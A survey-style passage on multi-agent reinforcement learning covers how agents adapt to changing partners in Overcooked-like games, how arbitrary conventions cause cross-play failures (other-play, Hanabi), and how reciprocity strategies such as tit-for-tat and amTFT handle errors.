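In this kitchen, c starts at 0.2 and falls to zero over the first 25 million of 30 million training steps. The agent gets no bonus in tests. Ma and colleagues measured the success rate over five episodes with an unfamiliar partner:

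| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 |
| PACE without the bonus | 0.173 |
| PACE without the bonus or the guessing task | 0.143 |
| Plain recurrent policy with memory across episodes | 0.111 |

A best response designed for each partner succeeds every time. The plain recurrent policy nearly always failed, even though it trained with varied partners and kept its memory between episodes. Learning to identify partners added little without the bonus, because the agent soon stopped visiting the lower room and its record then contained almost nothing that could identify a partner. With the bonus, it visited the room about once in five episodes. When Ma and colleagues replaced PACE's simple averaging of the record with a more powerful transformer, the success rate was much lower, possibly because the transformer overfitted the guessing task.

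Variety among the training partners also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues always used 18 training partners but varied how many recipes they preferred between them. The success rate was 0.193 with two recipes, 0.392 with four, 0.486 with six and 0.553 with all nine. Most of this benefit may come from having met each preference in training, with little carrying over to new ones. If the test partners were spread evenly over the nine recipes, an agent that had only learned to serve two of them would have a success rate of at most 0.22, which is close to the measured 0.193.

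### Recovering by clearing the record

Ma and colleagues trained PACE only with partners who never changed, then tested it over ten episodes with a new partner from the sixth. The agent wasn't told when the change would come. Instead, a hand-written rule cleared its record after any episode i whose score Rᵢ met this condition:

Rᵢ < 0.8 × (best score so far) + 0.2 × (worst score so far)

PACE's success rate was 0.435 when the partner changed during play and 0.553 when the partner stayed the same. Its score recovered after the change, so an agent does not need to train with partner changes if something else removes the evidence about the previous partner.

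The loss after the partner change may be larger than the drop from 0.553 to 0.435, because 0.435 appears to be an average over all ten episodes, half of which came before the change. If the agent succeeded at its usual rate of 0.553 in the first five episodes, it averaged only about 0.32 in the last five. That would be a loss of 43 per cent after the change, compared with a 21 per cent fall in the overall average.

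Some of this loss comes from the rule itself. The agent learns about the change only from its score at the end of the sixth episode, so it plays that whole episode with an outdated record. An ordinary bad episode with the same partner can also clear the record. If each episode counts only as a success or a failure, every failure after the first success does so. As written, the rule also keeps using the best score from before the change, so an agent that failed again while getting to know its new partner would lose what it had just learned. Ma and colleagues do not report how the same agent does without clearing, so the benefit of the rule is unknown.

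Two other methods did no worse when the partner changed, but only because neither had learned to cooperate. The plain recurrent policy scored 0.120 with changing partners and 0.111 with fixed ones, and LIAMX, a version of LIAM whose memory spans episodes, scored 0.116 and 0.099.

### A memory that renews itself

CooT, the sequence model of Wang and colleagues, keeps a record of the last five episodes, dropping the oldest when a new one is added, and has no rule for detecting a partner change. For training, Wang and colleagues collected play from 36 partners with different preferences, each paired with an agent trained as its best response. CooT receives five episodes with one partner, plus a separate situation from the game, and is trained to predict what that partner's best response would do there. Because all five episodes come from the same pair, records that mix two partners first appear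 in testing.

The switch test used three kinds of partner. One is penalised for staying in the same place ("active"), one is rewarded for it ("still"), and one is heavily penalised for taking dishes from the dispenser ("dish-averse"). The average recovery time of 3.67 episodes hides a wide spread:

| Old partner | New partner | Episodes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still | 6 |
| Still | Active | 5 |
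| Active | Dish-averse | 6 |
| Dish-averse | Active | 2 |
| Still | Dish-averse | 2 |
| Dish-averse | Still | 1 |

CooT's memory holds five episodes, so the sixth episode with a new partner is the first it plays with nothing from the old partner in memory. The longest recoveries took about that long, so in three of the six cases CooT may have recovered simply because the old episodes dropped out. In the faster recoveries, it may have given more weight to recent episodes, or its old way of playing may already have suited the new partner fairly well. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by emptying the memory at the switch, or by lengthening it and checking whether recovery slowed in proportion.

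Wang and colleagues found that CooT's performance improved as its context grew to five episodes, then declined as it grew further, which they attribute to outdated information. Even with a fixed partner, the older episodes show how the two played together before CooT had adapted. Performance also dropped when they shuffled all the steps in the record, but not when they shuffled blocks of 20 steps and kept the order within each block. CooT therefore seems to depend more on short sequences of behaviour than on the long-term order of events.

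Wang and colleagues ran the switch test on only CooT and in only one layout. But their broader comparison, which used fixed partners, shows that how an agent uses its memory matters. CooT's return averaged 68.8 over five layouts. A recurrent policy trained to imitate best responses scored 52.9, though its memory covered only the current episode, and PACE scored 36.0. PACE also did worse than HSP, a recurrent policy trained with a varied population of partners, which scored 56.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that PACE's summary of its partner is misleading when the partner is unlike any it trained with. The game may also explain part of the difference, because agents in standard Overcooked can see the whole kitchen and so benefit much less from a bonus for going to look.

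### Memory and varied partners without adaptation

Jing and colleagues tested on a large scale whether a large enough memory and enough different partners will produce an agent that adapts, as these results might suggest. They used in-context reinforcement learning, where a sequence model with frozen weights is supposed to improve by reading its own history of play. Their data came from agents learning to play with 80 different partners, and totaled about 150 million steps after they filtered out the poorer learning runs.

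The two main models tested were Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based. Algorithm Distillation learns from complete records of another agent's training, from its unskilled early episodes to its last, so that it will improve in the same way when it plays with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict what a fully trained agent would do, given earlier play with the same partner. The test partners followed hand-written rules and chose a different action from the training partners in more than half of the situations compared.

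In familiar layouts, Algorithm Distillation earned an average return of 8.1, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that acted at random each earned 7.4. In unfamiliar layouts, the random agent earned 8.0, Algorithm Distillation 2.6 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 6.9. In one difficult layout with the least helpful partners, the random agent scored 0, while the two models scored −18.0 and −23.4 because the game deducts points for wrong deliveries. The models' returns hardly rose over 100 episodes with the same partner.

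Jing and colleagues then tried to remove the likely causes one at a time:

- **Missing information.** Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area, so they gave the models the partner's actual actions. The average return of Algorithm Distillation rose from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar layouts and fell from 2.6 to −0.5 in unfamiliar ones. The learning curves stayed flat.
- **Too little memory.** They extended the history from 500 steps to as many as 10,000, or about 100 episodes. This helped a little in some layouts but did not reverse the result in the hardest ones.
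- **The wrong kind of memory.** Replacing the transformer in Algorithm Distillation with a recurrent network raised the return from −7.9 to −6.5 in one layout and from 5.5 to 6.0 in another.
- **Too small a model.** Tripling the number of layers and training for five times as long brought modest gains.
- **The training objective.** A model trained to maximise return, instead of predicting actions, earned 8.3 in familiar layouts and 3.4 in unfamiliar ones.
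- **Partners that were too unfamiliar.** With new partners of the same general kind as the training partners, returns were moderately better, but the agents still showed no strong improvement during play.

These checks make a shortage of memory or data an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against a shortage of information. A partner's action, such as "interact", is hard to interpret if the agent can't see whether the partner is standing at a pot or a serving counter. Comparing the models with a random agent also doesn't show how well any agent could have done with the least helpful partners.

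The training data may be a more basic problem. An agent that learns from scratch improves mostly because it learns to cook, so a model that imitates its progress gets many examples of learning the game and perhaps few of learning about a partner. By default, the models also receive only 500 steps of a 14,600-step record, about 3 per cent of the learning process, and the agent may barely improve in that time. The longer histories should have helped with that, so the short window is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

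CooT shows that a closely related model can adapt to new partners. Wang and colleagues used fewer partners, 36 instead of 80, but chose ones with different preferences and trained CooT on the best response to each. Their kitchens were fully visible, and the test partners came from the same kind of population as the training partners. Any of these differences might explain the better result, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time between the two set-ups.

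Both agents that failed had memory and varied partners. The plain recurrent policy in Ma and colleagues' kitchen had not learned to look for the information it needed, and the agent without influence in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment had little reason to remember what its partner was good at. Varied partners seem to help when their differences change what the agent should do and the agent can observe those differences during play. These findings are not specific to partner changes, but an agent that can't adapt to a fixed partner over 100 episodes is unlikely to adapt to a new one halfway through.

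### Reading the team afresh at every step

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty if it doesn't have to infer who its partners are. The furniture-carrying policy of Cao and colleagues, published in November 2026, receives a separate input for each current teammate at every control step. Another calculation divides the places around the table's rim among the carriers present, taking their abilities into account. If a carrier leaves, its input disappears and the calculation divides that carrier's places among the others.

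The team changed mid-carry in two demonstrations, and nobody fell in either. In one, a newcomer entered at three seconds, five metres from the table, and gripped the rim at about six seconds. The enlarged team put the table down at about 15 seconds. In the other, a carrier let go at 6.7 seconds, and the rest delivered the table at about 17 seconds.

The simulator updates the list of teammates the moment one joins or leaves, so the policy never has to work out from behaviour that its team has changed, which is the step that caused trouble for most of the agents above. The policy also depends on accurate physical descriptions of the agents. With fixed teams, it succeeded in 93.0 per cent of episodes. When Cao and colleagues gave each agent a teammate's description in place of its own, the success rate fell to 71.2 per cent, and with the description of a very different body it fell to 66.2 per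 cent. Moderate random errors in the descriptions did much less harm. The evidence on arrivals and departures is much weaker, because it comes from only one episode of each. Repeating both with many teams, and with a delay before the list of teammates is updated, would show how well the policy tolerates these changes when an agent has to notice them for itself.

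## Conventions that fit only the partners an agent trained with

An agent may quickly recognise a new partner and still fail to cooperate, because it learned only one way to coordinate during training. In Zhang and colleagues' foraging game, a version of Fastap without clustering recognised new teammates promptly but earned much less than the full method.

### A matching game

Suppose two players each choose A or B at the same time. Both receive 1 point if their choices match and 0 if they don't. One pair trains together and settles on A, while another pair trains separately and settles on B. Each pair then scores 1 in every round. A mixed pair, with one player from each, scores 0 in every round, although both players still make the choice that earned them 1 point with their original partners.

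"Always play A" is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. The regularity sustains itself because neither player gains by abandoning it alone.

Nothing in the game favours A, so chance decides which convention self-play produces. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, their expected score is

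V = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of V with respect to p is 2q − 1, so raising p increases the score when q is even slightly above one half. Likewise, raising q increases the score when p is above one half. Two learners that both start out slightly more likely to play A therefore push each other towards always playing A, while two that start out slightly more likely to play B end up always playing B. The initial difference comes from the random starting weights.

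Once a pair has settled on A, neither player sees B again, so neither practices responding to it. Suppose the partner switches to B with 100 rounds left, and players can see each other's last action. A player that copied the partner would lose one round and score 99. But training never rewarded copying, so the network may go on playing A even if its hidden state records every B perfectly.

### Other-play and first meetings

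Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) addressed arbitrary conventions in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a separately trained agent at the first meeting. The usual measure is cross-play, the score when agents from independent training runs play together.

In one simple game, two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so players from different training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is worth slightly less, but it is the only one that players who haven't trained together can both single out.

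Other-play finds this lever by using the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. It trains a pair of policies π and σ to maximise

E_φ V(π, φ(σ))

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each player gets its own random relabelling in each training episode. A player that always pulls lever 3 then has a partner that pulls any of the nine equally often, and averages 0.11. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so two players who choose it always score 0.9.

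Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. They added other-play to an existing method, SAD, and trained 12 models of each kind, with different network designs and random seeds. The auxiliary task in the table is to predict whether a card is ready to play or discard.

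| Training | With own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents score almost identically with their own partners, and these scores don't predict the failures in cross-play. In one mismatch between SAD agents, a player hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

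Other-play removes codes that depend on particular colours, because swapping the colours would scramble them, but it doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are swapped.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note that other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and that it can still have several best solutions that clash. They instead give agents a large bonus during training for keeping their actions random. They proved that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a large bonus reached nearly perfect cross-play. But in Yokai, another card game, a bonus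 large enough to make all runs agree produced an extremely poor policy.

Neither method was designed for a partner that changes. Hu and colleagues assume that the players meet once and have no time to revise the policies they learned in training. Each relabelling lasts for a whole episode, so a partner never changes its convention during play. If a partner in a repeated lever game always pulled lever 3, an agent trained to pull lever 10 would score 0 in every round, while an agent that watched and copied its partner would soon score 1 per round.

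Even a policy that forms a convention during play may not be able to replace it. Suppose two players of the matching game choose at random until they match. Under one rule, they then repeat the matching action for the rest of the game. Under another, they repeat it only while it keeps matching and go back to choosing at random after a mismatch. If both players follow the same rule, they earn the same in training whichever rule it is, because no mismatch ever follows a match, so training doesn't favor either rule. But if the partner later switches to the other action for good, a player using the first rule scores 0 from then on, while a player using the second loses two rounds on average.

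### When a low score is not a clash of conventions

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, and Bob has to name the animal. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and the number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob can always answer correctly without any prior agreement, but agents trained in self-play learned only the bulbs their own partner used and failed with partners they hadn't trained with.

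Unfamiliar states also explain much of the loss in Overcooked, which shrank once training included them. In the Counter Circuit layout, agents' scores with their own partners rose from 163 to 184, and their cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so a shared convention can't explain the gain.

Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens where no fixed policy can coordinate with strangers, so players have to establish a convention as they play. In the simpler of the two, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play, and other-play agents scored 121 and −3. (The game has penalties, so scores can be negative.)

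Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues got much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (30 November 2026). Large language models wrote the policies as computer programs and improved them through self-play. In cross-play, programs from four models averaged between 120 and 218 in these two kitchens. Some programs formed conventions with their partner during play. Unfamiliar partners can therefore establish a convention within an episode, at least when a program explicitly provides for it. Partners did not change during an episode, so these scores do not show whether the programs could abandon one convention for another.

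*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes grouping varied training partners by how well they play together, then having the agent infer its partner's intent and adapt. Unlike other-play, this method gives the agent several responses to choose from.

### Agents that stopped using their observations

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could observe their partners but learned to ignore what they saw. In their game, four agents each choose one of four actions at every step and predict what the other three will choose. They share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. For comparison, Tessera and colleagues trained "blind" agents that received no observations.

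After training, partners that followed fixed cycles replaced two of the four agents. A partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then repeat. Each episode began at a random point in the cycle.

| Agents | With training partners | After two were replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feedforward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feedforward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

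The blind agents did nearly as well as the others with their training partners, because all four had settled into action patterns that were predictable without looking. Tessera and colleagues also measured mutual information (how much an agent's observation or hidden state reveals about its action) and found that it was low even for agents that could see. When the partners changed, sight and memory gave almost no advantage.

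The fall is about what guessing at the newcomers would produce. If a learner still predicts the other learner correctly and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the two newcomers correctly, it is right (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 50 per cent of the time. This assumes that the score counts only the learners' predictions after the replacement, which is unclear from the paper.

Slow memory updating can't easily explain this result, because the new partners were there from the start of the test episode and the agents had no evidence about old partners to overcome.

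Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two of the cycling partners. Because the phase was random, no prearranged pattern could work. Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, feedforward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Mutual information rose significantly. The same kind of network could therefore use its observations and memory when the task required them. However, these agents trained with the kind of partner they had to predict, so their success doesn't show that they could handle a partner with a different kind of pattern.

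### Resetting a partner during training

If conventions come from two agents adapting to each other, interrupting that process might prevent them. Luo and Li (2026) tested this in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, as one of three interventions across 598 training runs. They compared MAPPO with Disco103, a learning rule that an automated search discovered in single-agent games. The tasks were a signalling game and a navigation game in which agents move to assigned places.

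In both arms of the experiment, Luo and Li reset the partner to an independent starting point partway through training, while the ego agent kept everything it had learned. The arms differed only in whether the partner then learned from its games with the ego agent or from separate games in a parallel copy of the environment.

The outcome was the ego agent's gain with ten unfamiliar partners, meaning its return with them minus the return of its untrained version, averaged over the period after the reset. Luo and Li then calculated an interaction effect:

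interaction = (switch − control) for Disco103 − (switch − control) for MAPPO

"Switch" and "control" are the gains in the two arms. The interaction was 0.0202 − 0.0057 = 0.0145 in navigation (95% confidence interval −0.0427 to 0.0842) and −0.0050 in the signalling game (95% confidence interval −0.0351 to 0.0258). Both intervals include zero, so there is no clear evidence that changing the source of the partner's experience affected the two learning rules differently.

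Luo and Li conclude that simple partner resets cannot overcome the effects of co-adaptation. This comparison can't support that conclusion because every run included a reset. It needed a control run without one.

The change in this experiment also came during training, not during a test episode. After the reset in navigation, the ego agent kept training for about 65,000 more steps, in 100-step episodes, so it had time to learn new responses. A frozen agent whose partner switches mid-episode can use only the responses it has already learned.

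A separate experiment by Luo and Li in Overcooked's Cramped Room gives more direct evidence of harmful habits. MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with their own partners and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. The agents and their unfamiliar partners spent 28 per cent of their steps colliding or blocking each other. When paired with scripted cooks that could work alone, untrained agents scored about 63 and trained agents about 11.

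These agents were also poorly trained. Even with their own partners, they delivered a soup in fewer than half of their episodes. In the same kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' fully trained agents scored 259 with their own partners and 257 in cross-play, although their cross-play partners were trained with the same algorithm and were probably more alike. Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, better than MAPPO, but only 2.81 with its own. It may have obstructed unfamiliar partners less than MAPPO did because it had learned less.

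### Slow recognition or a missing response

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by removing the need for recognition. One way is to clear the agent's memory at the switch. Another is to tell the agent what its new partner does. If it still fails with correct information and no outdated evidence, slow recognition is not the cause. In the matching game, three kinds of agent would give different results when a partner switches from A to B:

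| Agent | Nothing done | Memory cleared | Told that the partner plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can play both actions, but revises its memory slowly | Fails for a long time | Recovers soon | Recovers at once |
| Can play both actions, but cannot identify partners | Fails | Fails | Recovers at once |
| Has learned only to play A | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Clearing the memory is therefore not enough, because an agent that cannot identify its partner also fails that test.

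If an agent keeps an explicit belief about its partner, the experimenter can tell it about a new partner by overwriting that belief. A plain recurrent network has no input for such a message. Adding one and training the network to use it with both kinds of partner would teach it the response it may lack. A better method is to copy in the hidden state from an episode that the agent played with the new partner from the start. If the agent also failed throughout that episode, a probe could check whether the hidden state identifies the partner, as in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. If the hidden state clearly identifies a partner who plays convention B but the agent keeps playing A, that would be good evidence that the agent lacks the right response.

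Jing and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by giving their models the partner's actual actions, but the results were inconsistent. The models may still have failed to identify the partner's convention from those actions.

The test should also start from a situation the agent knows, such as a freshly reset kitchen. Otherwise, an unfamiliar state could cause the failure. If the agent still fails, the experimenter can train a copy of it with the new partner. If the copy soon learns to cooperate, the agent was capable of learning the response and only lacked the training.

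## Reciprocity and its response to errors and new partners

A convention works only with a partner that shares it. Reciprocity should work with more partners, because a reciprocating agent cooperates with anyone who cooperates and stops when they stop. In a social dilemma, this also gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. But one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations, and a reciprocal strategy that two agents learned together may not work with anyone else.

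### One error between two tit-for-tat players

A reciprocating agent has to cooperate first, retaliate against defection, and return to cooperation afterwards. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) take these requirements from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who called such strategies nice, provokable and forgiving. Tit-for-tat seems to meet all three. If a partner defects once and then cooperates unconditionally, tit-for-tat retaliates once and then cooperates again.

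Two tit-for-tat players have more trouble. Suppose the second player defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | D | C | D |
| Second player | C | D (error) | C | D | C |

Each now copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another error occurs. That error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection. Only another error can end mutual defection, and it returns them to alternating.

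Suppose each player makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε. The pair leaves mutual cooperation at a rate of about 2ε per round and returns to it from alternation at a rate of ε. The same rates apply to mutual defection. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The cooperation rate falls to one half, and with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1) the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random do equally well.

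The error rate does not appear in this result and affects only how soon the damage starts. At ε = 0.01, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short test could easily miss the problem. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which uses the same two-way model of error, notes that the opening move has no effect on the long-run average payoff either.

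Errors are worse when they only produce defection. The noisy tit-for-tat partner in *Melting Pot 2.0* errs only in this way, so if the ego agent plays exact tit-for-tat against it, the pair will eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, with a payoff of 1 each.

### What forgiveness costs

Generous tit-for-tat responds to a defection by choosing to cooperate with probability g. If errors flip each chosen move with probability ε, it actually cooperates after a defection with probability q = ε + g(1 − 2ε). Two such players cooperate on a fraction q/(q + ε) of their moves. At ε = 0.01, this is 50 per cent with g = 0 and about 97 per cent with g = 0.3.

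Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repairs errors in another way. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players use the rule and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that.

Both repairs leave a player more open to exploitation. The last two columns of this table ignore errors:

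| Strategy | Cooperation with a copy of itself at ε = 0.01 | Payoff against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.3 | 97% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | about 97% | 0.5 | 3 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round against a constant defector. With these payoffs, the defector averages 3 per round, the same as it would earn by cooperating, so it has no incentive to stop defecting.

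Generosity also has a limit. A partner that defects once against generous tit-for-tat gains 2 points, since it earns 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − g. The defection is unprofitable only if 3(1 − g) > 2, so g must be below one third. Frequent errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also lower this kind of limit. For games where players take turns, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives a limit of 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b), where cooperating reduces one player's payoff by c and raises the other's by b. If b is three times c, the limit falls from 0.67 with no errors to 0.58 when one move in ten goes wrong.

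Another fix is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as much more forgiving under noise than tit-for-tat. However, a partner who defects in every second round never triggers retaliation, and averages 4 points per round while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

Whether a strategy repairs errors can also depend on the partner and on the timing of moves. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compared strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 points each, and two win-stay, lose-shift players earned 106.5 each, because neither pair corrected its errors. But when a tit-for-tat player met a win-stay, lose-shift player, they earned 176.7 and 162.3 respectively. Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then tries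 cooperating again, earned 174.8 with a copy of itself. Against a constant defector, Forgiver lost 36.1 points, while tit-for-tat gained 5.1.

### Punishing by the size of the offence

In a grid world there is no single move to copy, so Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a version of tit-for-tat for such games, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works as follows:

1. Before play, train two pairs of policies by self-play. In one pair each agent maximises its own reward, and in the other each maximises the sum of both rewards. These are the selfish and the cooperative policies.
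2. Start the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would choose, simulate the game many times from that point, with the actual action in half of the runs and the cooperative one in the other half. Both players cooperate for the rest of each run.
3. Take the difference in the partner's average reward between the two sets of runs. This is the partner's gain from deviating, and the agent adds it to a running total.
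4. If the total passes a threshold, find by simulation the number of steps k for which selfish play would cost the partner more than α times that total, where α is greater than 1.
5. Play the selfish policy for k steps, reset the total to zero, and cooperate again.

Suppose a partner has gained 1 point by stealing, and it earns 0.1 points less per step under mutual selfish play than under mutual cooperation. With α = 2, the punishment must reduce the partner's earnings by more than 2 points, so it lasts 21 steps.

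After punishing a partner, an amTFT agent returns to cooperation whatever the partner did during the punishment. Tit-for-tat waits for its partner to cooperate first, which is how two tit-for-tat players get stuck retaliating against each other. Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT also judges an action by its value. If a partner takes an unusual route to its own coin and gains nothing by it, the estimated gain is zero on average and the agent keeps cooperating.

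Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in two games. In Coins, two players on a 5 × 5 grid get 1 point for any coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. The other game was a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and costs the opponent 2, so the best joint result is to keep the ball in play. They ran 1,000 games for each pair of strategies. The Coins results were:

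| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Change in score against a selfish player, compared with being selfish too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two amTFT agents did nearly as well as two unconditional cooperators, and only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. The pattern was the same in Pong, though a cooperating partner gained less there (2.5 points).

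Grim trigger did no better than constant selfishness, even with a copy of itself. This version compared its partner's actions with those its own cooperative policy would have taken, treated any difference as a betrayal, and never cooperated again. Harmless differences between two cooperative players were therefore enough to end cooperation, even though no errors were forced in these games.

To use this method, the agent must see the state and its partner's actions, know the partner's rewards, and simulate the game during play. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the rewards in the same way, which rules out clashes between conventions. For selfish play to work as a punishment, the partner's loss from permanent selfish play must exceed its largest possible one-step gain divided by the discount factor.

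Under these conditions, and with exact estimates, they proved that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent does. The proof does not directly cover two amTFT agents that make mistakes. If one starts punishing by mistake, the other may treat the selfish actions as defection and retaliate, and it may still be punishing when the first resumes cooperating. The score of 63 suggests that such retaliation was rare or brief in Coins. A test with forced mistakes would show how long it lasts.

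Simulated gains that average zero still vary, and the agent adds them up, so over a long game a cooperating partner's total can drift past the threshold for punishment. A higher threshold prevents some of these false alarms but lets a defecting partner take more before punishment starts.

The same training procedure produced the tournament's selfish opponents and amTFT's own selfish policy. Playing these unconditional strategies was a harder test for amTFT than playing only copies of itself, but the tournament included no partners designed by someone else. A selfish agent trained from scratch against amTFT in Coins also learned to cooperate.

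### Judging a partner by past rewards

The same two researchers also proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation, which avoids most of the simulation. According to *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), the agent prepares a cooperative and a selfish policy before play, then switches between them based on its own recent rewards, defecting when they are too low. It therefore does not have to observe the partner's actions. The drawback is that the agent cannot distinguish bad luck from a partner's defection if both reduce its rewards by the same amount.

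How quickly such an agent reacts depends on how far back its "recent" rewards go. Suppose it averages its rewards over the whole game and defects when the average falls below 2.5. It earns 3 points per round during n rounds of mutual cooperation, then 0 per round once its partner starts to defect. After m rounds of defection the average is 3n/(n + m), which reaches 2.5 when m = n/5. The agent therefore tolerates about 20 defections after 100 rounds of cooperation and about 200 after 1,000. An agent that assumes its partner cannot change is slow for a similar reason, because new evidence has to outweigh all the old evidence.

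Reconciliation is slow too. Suppose the agent stops cooperating after 100 good rounds and 20 betrayals, and 100 rounds of mutual defection follow at 1 point each. Its average is now 400/220, or about 1.8. If the partner then goes back to cooperating, the agent keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round until its average reaches 2.5 again. That takes 60 rounds, and few partners would keep cooperating for that long.

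An average over only the last ten rounds avoids both problems. One betrayal lowers it from 3 to 2.7, so the agent ignores an isolated error. A second betrayal within those ten rounds lowers it to 2.4, and the agent reacts, however long the two have cooperated. A partner who betrays the agent once every ten rounds would still escape punishment.

### Giving agents a reason to reciprocate

Eccles and colleagues left more of the work to learning. They trained two kinds of agent together: "innovators", which maximise their own reward, and "imitators", which receive an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator. The extra reward is

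r = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N measures how much an agent's recent actions helped or harmed the other. In one version the designers define N by hand, for instance by counting stolen coins. In the other, a network estimates how much each action of the innovator raises or lowers the imitator's future reward. Older actions count for less. If the weight shrinks by 10 per cent per step, an action has about a third of its original weight after ten steps, so the imitator can forgive.

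Selfish innovators learned to behave better because imitators responded to bad behaviour within the same episode. Groups with imitators earned more than groups of selfish agents in Coins and in the five-player games Cleanup and Harvest, the latter of which lets players strip an orchard bare. In Coins, however, groups with imitators fell far short of amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues suggest that having purely cooperative and purely selfish policies ready in advance helps.

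Only the imitators reciprocate in this design, so two agents cannot easily fall into the alternating retaliation that tit-for-tat can produce. When the innovators continued training without imitators, cooperation no longer increased their reward, and they went back to free-riding. The imitators learned alongside the innovators, so these experiments do not show how well the imitators would reciprocate with a new partner.

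Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents random shares of one another's rewards in each training episode, but no direct reward for reciprocity. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these shares, and the amount of noise differed between agents. An agent could not be sure whether its partner was a friend, so it had to judge from the partner's behaviour.

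This produces partners with different incentives. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates always loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. If a player puts weight w on its partner's reward and 1 − w on its own, cooperating changes its weighted reward by 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2. Even in a single round, a player therefore does better by cooperating if w is above one third and by defecting if w is lower.

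In the tests, agents had no share in each other's rewards and were given this information. Those trained with random shares of each other's rewards still cooperated with copies of themselves, while those trained without them always defected. Baker then paired the first group with fixed partners that always cooperated or always defected. Over ten rounds, the agents defected more against the defector, which shows that they had not simply learned to cooperate with everyone. Stable reciprocity required some uncertainty in training, as well as practice against older versions of the agents.

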